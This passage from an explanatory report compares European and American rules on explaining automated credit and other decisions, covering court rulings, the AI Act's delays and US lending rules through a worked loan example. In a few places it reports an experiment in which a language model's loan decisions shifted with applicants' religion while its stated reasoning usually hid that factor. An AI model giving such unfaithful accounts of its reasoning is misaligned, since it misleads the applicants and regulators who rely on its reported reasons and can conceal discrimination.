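The lender has to check explanations in large numbers. One practitioner interviewed by Hossain and colleagues said their team usually looks at a sample, "which is not very satisfactory". Automatic checks help with some errors. For questions about images, Hossain and colleagues used one measure of whether an explanation's claims match the picture and added another of whether it omits anything relevant. In lending, the first would catch an invented debt. Both would probably miss the influence of religion, because the explanation makes no false claim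 about it and religion would not be on a list of relevant financial facts.

A lender can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model only to find debts, late payments and employment dates in an applicant's documents, then applying a readable formula to them. Staff could check those facts against the documents, and the formula would show how the facts produced the score. The lender would lose any accuracy the model might gain from the rest of the file, but it could explain the decision.

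A regulator can learn most from paired applications like those in the loan experiment. They measure a model's behaviour across many cases, regardless of the reasons it gives, and require no access to its internals. Detecting a difference as small as 3.7 percentage points takes thousands of applications, so a regulator would need the lender or its supplier to allow that many tests. The Jacobian lens requires access to a model's internals. Anthropic has published code that anyone can use on models with public parameters, but outsiders cannot apply it to a commercial model such as Claude without its developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

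## European rules on explanation, 2018 to 2026

When the GDPR took effect in May 2018, it was unclear how much a lender had to tell a refused applicant. Over the next eight years, official bodies published guidance, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on two disputes about credit scores, and the EU adopted new laws that also require explanations, though it has since postponed some of these requirements.

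### Official guidance

Fifty-two experts appointed by the European Commission, the EU's executive, published the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in April 2019. They made "explicability" one of four ethical principles, alongside human autonomy, prevention of harm and fairness. Under the guidelines, an explanation should suit the expertise of the person who receives it, and the need for one grows with the damage that a wrong output could do. For "black box" systems, whose outputs nobody can explain, the experts recommended other safeguards, such as records that let an auditor retrace what the system did.

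In May 2020 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the United Kingdom, and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, gave more practical advice in *Explaining Decisions Made with AI*. They distinguished six types of explanation:

| Type | What it would cover in the loan example |
|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the applicant scored 44 |
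| Responsibility | Who built and runs the model, and whom to ask for a human review |
| Data | Which records the lender used, and where they came from |
| Fairness | What the lender did to prevent discrimination |
| Safety and performance | How accurate and reliable the scores are |
| Impact | What the score means for this applicant and for borrowers in general |

The loan model's formula provides only the first. The ICO and the Turing Institute had also consulted two citizens' juries, whose members valued explanations more in recruitment and criminal justice than in medicine, where they tended to put accuracy first. Neither document was binding, so a refused applicant still depended on how courts interpreted the GDPR.

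### When a score is a decision

The first major ruling concerned SCHUFA, the German credit bureau that in 2014 had won the right to keep its formula secret. SCHUFA gave a bank negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, and the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

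The data protection authority of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. Noguera's *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)* explains that SCHUFA calculated scores automatically but did not grant or refuse loans, while the bank made that decision with an employee involved. If the judges looked only at the final step, Article 22 might apply to neither SCHUFA nor the bank.

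On 7 December 2023 the CJEU answered yes. It set out three conditions for Article 22 and found that SCHUFA's scoring met all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges thought it broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay.
2. The decision must come solely from automated processing. SCHUFA's scoring did.
3. It must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low.

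The score is therefore itself a decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. The judges also gave a practical reason. If the bank alone were treated as making the decision, the applicant could not demand the logic behind the score from SCHUFA, which would have decided nothing, or get it from the bank, which generally does not have it.

The ruling also affected whether scoring was lawful. Article 22 allows such decisions in only three situations, one of which is authorisation by law. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision on credit scores was sufficient authorisation, because it regulated the use of scores and not their production. The CJEU left that question to the German judges.

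The judges did not say how much reliance counts as "drawing strongly" on a score. A lender that regularly approved people with low scores after looking at their income and savings could argue that the score did not determine its decisions. Noguera expects the reasoning to spread to other sectors that rely heavily on automated scores, such as insurance, housing and employment.

In the loan example, suppose a credit bureau runs the model and sends the bank a score of 44. If the bank's staff almost always refuse people below 60, the bureau has made an automated decision and owes the applicant an explanation. The ruling is less clear about a bank that runs the model itself and has a loan officer sign the refusal. The gap in protection that the judges described would not arise, because the bank both holds the formula and makes the final decision. The applicant would have to show that the loan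 officer's involvement was a formality.

### A phone contract for €10 a month

The second ruling dealt with what an explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved in the assessment.

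The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrecy exempted it from saying more. In October 2019 a federal court found that the agency had broken the law, because telling CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting" did not let her understand how it had arrived at her score. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the judgment, decided that the agency had already done enough, although it had told her nothing new. CK challenged that decision in Vienna's administrative court.

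The Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. As the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records, the expert listed four things:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value that CK had received for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

For the loan model, the expert would have asked for the applicant's debts, late payment and employment dates, the formula, the points for each factor, and the level at which a debt becomes "high". He also wanted the agency to list other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so she could check whether it had treated her consistently.

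The Vienna court wanted such detail because the agency's information appeared to be false. It showed that CK had a very good credit rating, but the actual profiling had classed her as unable to afford €10 a month.

### What the court required

On 27 February 2025 the CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a "genuine right to an explanation" of how an automated decision works and of its result. The judges first interpreted the word "meaningful", which describes the information people must receive. Some language versions of the GDPR emphasise that the information must be useful, others that it must be important or easy to understand, and the judges treated these meanings as complementary. They then considered the purpose of the right, reasoning that a person who does not understand the reasons for a decision cannot effectively express her view of it or contest it, as Article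 22(3) entitles her to do.

The ruling settles most of the academic dispute in favour of scholars such as Selbst and Powles, who had argued for a practical test of whether information is meaningful. The judges used recital 71, which is not binding, to interpret the binding Article 15. They also left out the recital's phrase "reached after such assessment", so the right to an explanation covers the automated decision itself and not just what an employee decides on review.

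However, the judges did not adopt the expert's list as the standard. According to the CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to count as an explanation. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

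CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Swiss legal commentary, calls this a good method and links it to the counterfactual explanations that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. The court suggested this method but did not require it. A lender could choose another form of explanation if it let the applicant understand how the lender had used her data.

The words "actually applied" are at least as important for research on explanation, because they amount to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A lender that gave a believable reason its model had not used would break the rule, even if that reason satisfied the applicant.

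Trade secrets can limit what the person sees, but an organisation cannot simply refuse to answer. It must give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The judges applied the same procedure to information about other people, such as the comparison scores the expert had requested. Austrian law had generally denied access that would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow this.

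The compromise is sensible but only partly resolves CK's main difficulty. A short explanation in plain language is easier to understand than a formula, but harder to check. An applicant who receives the loan model can work out that 44 is correct, but if she learns only that she would have been approved with less debt, she has to trust the lender or persuade an authority to examine its model.

### Providers, deployers and affected people

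The GDPR applies to personal data whatever technology an organisation uses. The EU AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, regulates AI systems themselves. Its strictest rules short of a ban apply to high-risk AI systems, and Annex III lists the relevant uses. The list includes evaluating people's creditworthiness, with an exception for detecting fraud, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

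The Act distinguishes between the *provider*, which develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it. A software company that sells a scoring system is a provider and the bank that buys it is a deployer, while a bank that builds its own system is both.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also include instructions that describe the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the data it needs. Where applicable, the instructions must cover the system's ability to supply information that helps to explain its output. This last duty only requires the provider to describe whatever explanation functions exist. Article 13 does not name a method such as SHAP or set a level of faithfulness.

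Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The experiments on clinicians and online workers suggest that a heat map alone will not achieve this. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

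None of these articles entitles the loan applicant to an explanation. Article 86 does. She may ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right is subject to several conditions:

- The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Systems for critical infrastructure, such as power and water supply, are excluded.
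- The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.
- She must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.
- EU or national law may create exceptions.
- The right applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide it.

Article 86 does not contain the word "solely", so it can help someone whose case a human decided on the basis of a score. Article 22 of the GDPR leaves that situation in doubt. But the explanation that Article 86 requires is narrower. A bank could explain the system's role by saying that its loan officer refuses anyone who scores below 60 unless there are special circumstances, and the main elements of the decision by saying that the applicant had high debt and a late payment. It might never have to explain how the model turned those facts into a score of 44. CDBF thinks the CJEU's ruling on Dun & Bradstreet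 could influence how courts interpret Article 86, in which case courts might expect a fuller explanation.

Enforcement is also less certain. The Act's list of fines covers breaches of the provider's and deployer's main duties but not of Article 86, so penalties for breaching that article depend on national law. A person can complain to the national authority that supervises AI systems on the market.

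The Act may not cover the loan model. Under its definition, an AI system must infer how to generate its outputs, and a recital excludes systems based on rules defined only by people. If the lender's staff chose the numbers 10, 6, 12 and 8 by hand, only the GDPR and credit law would apply. If a program learned those numbers from past loans, the Act might apply to the same formula.

### The postponement of July 2026

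The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed many of them shortly before that date. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attribute the postponement to delays in producing technical standards and in setting up the national bodies that would supervise and certify systems, which together had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

The regulation, also known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It delays Sections 1 to 3 of the AI Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13, 14 and 26, until 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Provisions without a date of their own still apply from 2 August 2026, as FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) notes.

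| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | What | From (Annex III systems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | A system whose output the deployer can interpret, with instructions | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | Provider | People who oversee the system | A design that allows effective oversight | 2 December 2027 |
| 26(11) | Deployer | Affected person | Notice that it uses the system to make or support decisions about her | 2 December 2027 |
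| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Unsettled |

Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. The law firm White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), says the deferral is limited to Chapter III. On that reading, the loan applicant could have invoked Article 86 since 2 August 2026. But neither White & Case nor FPF mentions Article 86, and two other provisions make this conclusion doubtful.

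The first is Article 6, which classifies the systems listed in Annex III as high-risk. It belongs to Section 1 of Chapter III, so most of it will not apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring.

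If she won that argument, Article 111(2) would create another problem. Under that provision, the Act applies to operators of older high-risk systems only if the systems' design changes significantly after the rules of Chapter III take effect. "Operator" includes the deployer, and the exemption covers the whole Act except its bans. Every scoring system in use in 2026 was on the market before December 2027, so its deployer appears to be exempt for now.

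The applicant's best answer would be that Article 111 exists to spare companies from redesigning old products, and explaining a decision requires no redesign. She could add that the legislators changed many dates in 2026 but not the date for Chapter IX. These arguments are reasonable, but the wording of Article 111 is against her. Unless a ruling or official guidance settles the point, she should not count on Article 86 before December 2027.

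### Systems that may stay exempt

Article 111 could exempt some high-risk systems from the AI Act long after the new dates. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, says in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) that a hiring system placed on the market before 2 December 2027 may stay outside it indefinitely unless someone substantially alters the system. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, calls the provision a loophole and warns that it rewards companies for selling risky systems early. Soares wrote before the amendment was adopted, but the final text keeps the exemption and ties it to the new dates.

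Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment also clarifies who benefits from the exemption. The Commission's original proposal explained that if a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the date, later units of the same type are also exempt as long as the design stays the same. A bank could therefore buy an exempt scoring system in 2029.

How long the exemption lasts for credit scoring will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. Lenders regularly retrain their models on recent loans. If retraining alone counted, most lenders would soon lose the exemption, but if only a new type of model counted, they could keep it for many years. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the systems change.

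Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is used to make or support decisions about them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* lists this duty as subject to a grace period. Until the duty applies, an applicant may have no reason to think there is a system to ask about.

### Consumer credit and platform work

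The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive may be more useful to borrowers than the AI Act. Member states had to adopt laws implementing it by 20 November 2025 and must apply them from 20 November 2026. The directive covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" agreements, but not mortgages.

If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. This includes the right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, covering the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. The consumer can also express a view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. The word "involves" is broader than the GDPR's "solely", so a lender cannot avoid the duty by having an employee confirm the score.

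A lender that refuses a credit application must tell the consumer without delay and, where relevant, say that it used automated processing and that the consumer can ask for a human assessment. If the refusal is based on a credit database, the lender must also identify the database and the kinds of data it considered. Because of these rights, credit applicants have less need of Article 86 of the AI Act, which applies only where other EU law does not provide the same right. Article 86 will matter more to job applicants, students and people who claim public benefits.

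If a member state is late in adopting its law, a consumer generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private bank.

The Platform Work Directive, which member states must implement by 2 December 2026, sets more specific rules for people who find work through digital platforms, such as drivers and couriers. A platform must disclose the main factors in its automated decisions and their relative importance. A worker can ask for an oral or written explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with an authorised contact person.

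If the platform suspends or closes a worker's account or refuses payment, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can request a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. A human must make any decision to suspend or close an account. Loan applicants have no comparable right to learn the relative importance of each factor, although the CJEU's standard may sometimes lead to the same result.

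### Standards and proposed changes to the GDPR

Terms like "sufficiently transparent" in Article 13 are too general for an engineer to build from. The AI Act relies on technical standards for the details, and a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC is writing them. Companies do not have to use the standards, but once the Commission has accepted one and published its reference, authorities must presume that a system following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. One draft covers record-keeping, transparency and human oversight.

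A standard can require a provider to document its explanation method and test it with users. But unless the standard also specifies what the explanation is for, the provider can choose whichever measure of faithfulness suits its method. The presumption of conformity does not cover Article 86, so a bank that followed every standard would still have to decide for itself what counts as a "clear and meaningful" explanation.

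The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 so that it lists the situations in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Under the proposal, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made it. Organisations could also refuse access requests they consider abusive, such as those made for purposes other than data protection. This could lead to disputes over applicants who use Article 15 to gather evidence for a lawsuit. Parliament and the member states were still negotiating these changes when White & Case described the package after the AI Omnibus took effect.

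### The United Kingdom's separate path

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR when it left the EU, but CJEU rulings made after 2020 do not bind its courts. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then loosened the rules on automated decisions. Since 5 February 2026, organisations have generally been able to make significant decisions by computer without showing that a contract requires it or that the person has consented. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data.

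In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement". Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' commentary, reports that under the ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, involvement is meaningful only if someone actively reviews the decision before it takes effect, so a token signature is not enough. The draft also makes the organisation that uses an automated output responsible for the decision, even if it bought the tool from someone else.

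The ICO found that many employers using recruitment tools were probably making solely automated decisions without telling candidates, and that some did not realise they were doing so. Since 12 May 2026 the ICO has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which Mondaq expects to take effect in 2027. Courts will have to take the code into account, which they do not have to do with the 2020 guidance. British applicants can still ask for meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but British courts may decide for themselves whether this entitles applicants to as much information as it does in the EU.

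### A letter to the refused applicant

Suppose a bank in the EU uses the loan model to refuse the applicant automatically, and she asks for an explanation under Article 15 of the GDPR. The bank normally has a month to reply. Suppose also that it treats debts above 40% of annual income as high and employment of less than a year as short. A letter that meets the CJEU's standard could read:

> Our computer system refused your loan application without human involvement. You scored 44 points and needed at least 60. Everyone starts with 80 points, and we used three facts about you to make deductions. We deducted 10 points because your debts are 45% of your annual income, and we treat anything above 40% as high. We deducted 6 because a credit bureau, whose address is below, reports one late payment, and 12 because you have been in your job for eight months, and we treat less than a year as short.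 We deducted another 8 because you have both high debt and a late payment. If your debts had been 40% of your income or less, you would have scored 62 and we would have approved the loan. Without the late payment you would have scored 58, and with a year in your job 56, so neither change alone would have been enough. Both together would have brought you to 70. You can ask a member of staff to review this decision, tell us why you disagree and contest the result. You can also ask us or the credit bureau to correct wrong data, and you can complain to the data protection authority.

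The third paragraph contains the whole formula. The CJEU objected to complex formulas, but this one is short enough for most people to follow. A bank that considered the deductions secret could omit them and the alternative scores, and say only which changes would have led to approval. If the applicant thought this was too little, the bank would have to show the formula to the authority or a court, which would decide how much she could see. If the bank wrote only that it had considered "debt, payment history and employment", she would learn even less than CK did from Dun & Bradstreet's remark about equal weighting.

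The fourth paragraph is the most useful to her because it tells her which changes would be enough. The bank can also write it without ranking the reasons, which the attribution methods ranked differently. If the bank replaced its formula with a neural network, it could still write this paragraph by rerunning the network with altered data. However, it would have to choose which changes to report, since a network with fifty inputs would have far too many for one letter.

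If a loan officer had made the decision after seeing the score, the first paragraph would have to explain what she considered apart from the 44 points and why she did not depart from the score. The applicant would then rely on the national law that implements the Consumer Credit Directive, since the GDPR's right to information about the decision's logic might not apply.

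## American rules on explanation, 2018 to 2026

The United States has no general federal law on personal data or on AI, so what an American can learn about an automated decision depends on the kind of decision. Since 2018 the federal government has published several sets of principles for explaining AI, but none gave individuals a right they could enforce. Lenders have a much older duty to give reasons for refusing credit, whatever technology they use. California and Colorado are due to apply broader rules from January 2027.

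### Federal principles

Explanation entered federal policy through a February 2019 executive order on American leadership in AI, according to *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023). The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to plan the government's work on AI standards. NIST's plan listed nine areas for standards, including trustworthiness, which covered explainability.

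In September 2021 NIST published four principles of explainable AI:

- *Explanation*: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- *Meaningful*: the people who receive the explanation can understand it.
- *Explanation accuracy*: the explanation correctly reflects how the system reached its output.
- *Knowledge limits*: the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

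The third principle is equivalent to faithfulness. A lender that told the refused applicant she had moved house too often would meet the first two principles but fail the third, because the loan model does not use addresses. The fourth matters when the lender knows little about an applicant. Someone who has just moved to the country has no record of late payments, so the loan model would treat her as if she had always paid on time. A system that followed the fourth principle would instead pass her application to a person.

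NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, after Congress had asked for voluntary guidance. The framework lists explainability and interpretability among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, and advises organisations to explain, validate and document their models when they measure risks. Nannini and colleagues criticise it for not describing methods or setting requirements for particular users. It could have specified who should receive an explanation and when, even though a framework for every industry could hardly prescribe methods such as Shapley values or counterfactuals.

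The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, published in October 2022, came closest to a personal right to an explanation. Under its principle of "notice and explanation", people should know how and why an automated system contributed to an outcome that affects them, even if it was not the only input. The principle would therefore still apply if a lender had a loan officer sign an automated refusal, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR might not. The explanation should also suit its purpose, its audience and the level of risk. But the Blueprint was not law, so nobody could sue a lender for ignoring it.

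President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had even less to do with explanation. *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Chung, Chung and colleagues, 2024) counted about 80 uses of "safe", "secure" and related words in the order, and one reference to explaining AI. That reference was about clarifying what the government expects of regulated companies' ability to explain their use of AI models. The order did not bind the organisations that deploy AI. It created no right to an explanation, so no one lost such a right when President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

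### Credit models that a lender cannot explain

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires employers, landlords and insurers who use a credit score to turn someone down to disclose the key factors that lowered the score. Unlike lenders, they do not have to give all their own reasons for the decision. Chung and colleagues therefore exaggerate slightly when they call the Equal Credit Opportunity Act the only binding American requirement on explainability.

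The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, applied the lending rules to complex models in two circulars, which are policy statements for the authorities that enforce consumer law. In May 2022 it released Circular 2022-03 (Federal Register, 2022), which covers lenders whose algorithms prevent them from accurately identifying why they refused an applicant. In the CFPB's view, these lenders must still give the applicant specific reasons, and the law bars them from using a model that prevents them from doing so. They cannot defend themselves by saying that they do not understand their own methods.

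This amounts to a conditional ban on some black boxes. In a footnote, the CFPB addressed lenders that try to comply by using a post hoc method such as SHAP. Because post hoc explanations only approximate a model, the lender must be able to validate their accuracy, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. The CFPB did not specify a test, and the common measures of faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently, so a lender could not have known which result would satisfy a regulator.

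The second circular, from September 2023, dealt with vague reasons. The CFPB's sample notice has a checklist of 23 reasons and one open field, according to National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Lenders may not simply tick the nearest item if it is not the real reason. CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) gives these examples:

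| What the lender's model relied on | Reason that would probably be inadequate |
|---|---|
| The applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" |
| The kinds of shops where a customer spends money, or what she buys there | "Purchasing history" |
| References from banks only | "Insufficient credit references" |

In the second case the lender would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or goods. In a 2008 complaint, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, alleged that the credit card company CompuCredit had reduced customers' credit limits for using their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs. If the company had cited only "purchasing history", those customers could not have guessed what to change.

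### What survived the withdrawal

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*), among nearly 70 guidance documents it withdrew that day. National Law Review's *CFPB Withdraws Dozens of Guidance Documents as Part of Deregulatory Push* (2025) reports that the agency wanted to reduce unwarranted compliance burdens and overlap with other regulators. The CFPB also withdrew a 2024 circular on algorithmic scores in hiring and promotion.

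The withdrawal did not change lenders' basic duty, because the circulars were statements of policy and imposed no legal requirements of their own. Under CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, the current text of Regulation B, a lender must still give specific reasons, including the principal ones. The official commentary, CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, still required in August 2026 that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Neither text makes an exception for complex models. Other federal regulators, state attorneys general and applicants can also enforce the Act, so enforcement does not depend entirely on the CFPB's priorities.

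Lenders no longer have the CFPB's warning about post hoc methods. Regulation B requires accurate reasons but does not specify how a lender must check them. A lender that relies on SHAP can now argue more easily that its usual tests are enough, although a court could still decide that the reasons were inaccurate. The rule against ticking the nearest item on the checklist is less likely to be lost, because it comes from an appendix to the regulation itself.

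Lenders must also explain refusals when a person takes part in the decision. If an applicant fails the scoring stage, the lender's reasons must come from the factors in the score. If she passes but a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If her score falls in a grey area and the officer's review leads to a refusal, the reasons must come from both stages.

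The accuracy requirement would be especially hard to meet for a lender that used a large language model and copied the model's stated reasons into its letters. In the experiment by Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, an applicant's religion changed some of a model's loan decisions, but the model usually did not cite religion in its reasoning. A letter based on that reasoning could misstate why the lender refused the applicant and conceal discrimination that the same Act prohibits.

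### The refused applicant's notice

For the applicant who scored 44, an American lender could send this notice, with its own name and address at the top:

> We cannot approve your loan application. The principal reasons are:
>
> 1. Amount of debt in relation to income
> 2. Length of employment
>
> We based our decision partly on a report from the credit bureau named below. The bureau did not take part in the decision and cannot tell you our reasons. You can get a free copy of the report if you ask within 60 days, and you can dispute anything in it that is inaccurate or incomplete.
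>
> The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status, or age if you are old enough to enter into a contract. They also may not discriminate because you receive public assistance or have in good faith used your rights under consumer credit law. The federal agency that oversees our compliance is named below.

The paragraph about the credit bureau follows the CFPB's sample wording. The notice leaves out the score of 44, the threshold of 60, the points for each factor and the changes that would have led to approval. The lender does not have to say that her employment was too short. She learns much less from it than from the European letter, but she would be entitled to these reasons even if a person had made the decision.

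The notice also leaves out the late payment. If that record is the bank's own mistake, the listed reasons give the applicant no cause to check it. Whether it appears depends on how the lender chooses its two principal reasons:

| Method | First reason | Second reason |
|---|---|---|
| Add each problem alone to a clean record | Short employment (12 points) | High debt (10) |
| Shapley values | High debt (14) | Short employment (12) |
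| Remove each problem alone from her record | High debt (18) | Late payment (14) |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation on network B, which gives the same scores as the loan model | Late payment (14) | Short employment (12) |

Every possible pair of reasons appears in the table, although the applicant and her score are the same in each row.

Regulation B does not settle the choice. The two methods in its commentary, which compare the applicant with people who just passed or with all applicants, both assume that each factor has its own points. In the loan model, the extra 8 points belong to a combination, so the lender first has to decide where to count them. The next table shows how far the applicant then falls short on each factor, assuming that nearly all the lender's applicants have clean records:

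| Where the lender counts the extra 8 points | Compared with people who just passed | Compared with all applicants (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| High debt | Debt 18 | Debt 18, employment 12, late payment 6 |
| Late payment | Debt 10, late payment 8 | Late payment 14, employment 12, debt 10 |
| Half under each | Debt 14, late payment 4 | Debt 14, employment 12, late payment 10 |

Short employment never appears as a reason under the first comparison but always ranks second under the other. The commentary also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison. Three of the four rankings in the earlier table match one of these results, and the fourth gives the same two reasons as the Shapley values, but in reverse order. The lender therefore has wide discretion even though every input and weight is known.

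The lender could avoid the problem here by giving all three reasons, which is within the commentary's suggested limit of four. It could not do this with a neural network that has fifty inputs, because it would have to decide which reasons to leave out.

If a credit bureau had produced the score, the order of the reasons would also matter, because the Fair Credit Reporting Act defines the key factors as reasons listed in order of their effect on the score. The four methods rank the three problems in four different orders, and the definition leaves unclear whether "effect" means the effect of adding a problem, removing it or something in between.

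### Medical software that a doctor can check

In medicine, federal law encourages explanation by exempting some explainable software from regulation. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or certain signals. It must work with information about patients or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines, and give recommendations to health professionals. It must also let them independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

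The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explained the last condition in guidance issued in September 2022. The developer should describe in plain language how the software works, what data it is based on and how well it performed in clinical validation. The software should show clinicians the relevant facts about the patient and indicate when important data are missing. The FDA reasoned that a clinician may have no time to review this information in an emergency, so software for urgent decisions would not normally qualify.

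The FDA revised the guidance in January 2026. It had expected exempt software to offer a clinician several options. It now does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Clinicians must still be able to review the basis of the recommendation.

An additive model that used hospital records to recommend treatment for pneumonia might qualify for the exemption if it showed its curves to the doctor. The doctor could then see that asthma lowered the estimated risk, and object. A developer can still sell an opaque model as a medical device, but must then meet the FDA's requirements. Software that reads X-rays does not qualify, however well it explains its output.

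The rule assumes that a clinician who can review a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The Michigan experiment gives reason to doubt this, since heat maps did little to protect clinicians from biased models. The full account the FDA asks for is a stronger aid than a heat map, but a busy doctor may not read it. The exemption also gives the patient no right to an explanation.

### California and Colorado

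California's privacy agency issued the state's rules on automated decision-making technology. The rules cover significant decisions, such as those about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, when technology replaces or substantially replaces a human decision-maker. The businesses covered include those with annual revenue above $25 million and those that trade in the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households. Businesses that already use the technology must comply by 1 January 2027.

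According to Mondaq, a business must notify people before it uses the technology on their data. The notice must explain why the business uses it, what kinds of data it processes and how much its output influences the decision. People can opt out, although in some cases a business may instead offer an appeal to a human reviewer. Afterwards, people can ask how the technology processed their information, what role its output played and whether a person reviewed it. The business must acknowledge the request within 10 business days and answer within 45 days, but it can extend the deadline for answering by another 45 days.

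The definition gives employers and lenders a reason to keep a person involved. Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains that human involvement counts only if the reviewer understands and evaluates the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A loan officer who confirms every score without looking at the file would not meet this test.

California also requires businesses to assess the risks of such systems in writing, including the assumptions and limits of their logic. For assessments made in 2026 and 2027, they must send material to the privacy agency by 1 April 2028. Applicants do not receive these documents, but a regulator may learn more from them than from thousands of individual requests. California's privacy law exempts much of the personal information that banks handle under federal financial privacy law, so the rules may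 help rejected job applicants more than rejected borrowers.

Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024. The Act would have required an organisation that used AI in an adverse decision to disclose the principal reasons for that decision, but the legislature postponed it and then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, in May 2026, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. The new law covers technology that "materially influence[s]" a consequential decision, so it can apply even if a person makes the final choice.

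The organisation must send a plain-language description of the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse outcome. The affected person can ask for certain personal data and correct errors in them. She can also ask for a human to review and reconsider the decision, as far as this is commercially reasonable. Developers must tell the organisations that use their systems about intended uses, training data, known limits and appropriate human review.

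| Rule | When it applies | What the affected person can learn | What she can do |
|---|---|---|---|
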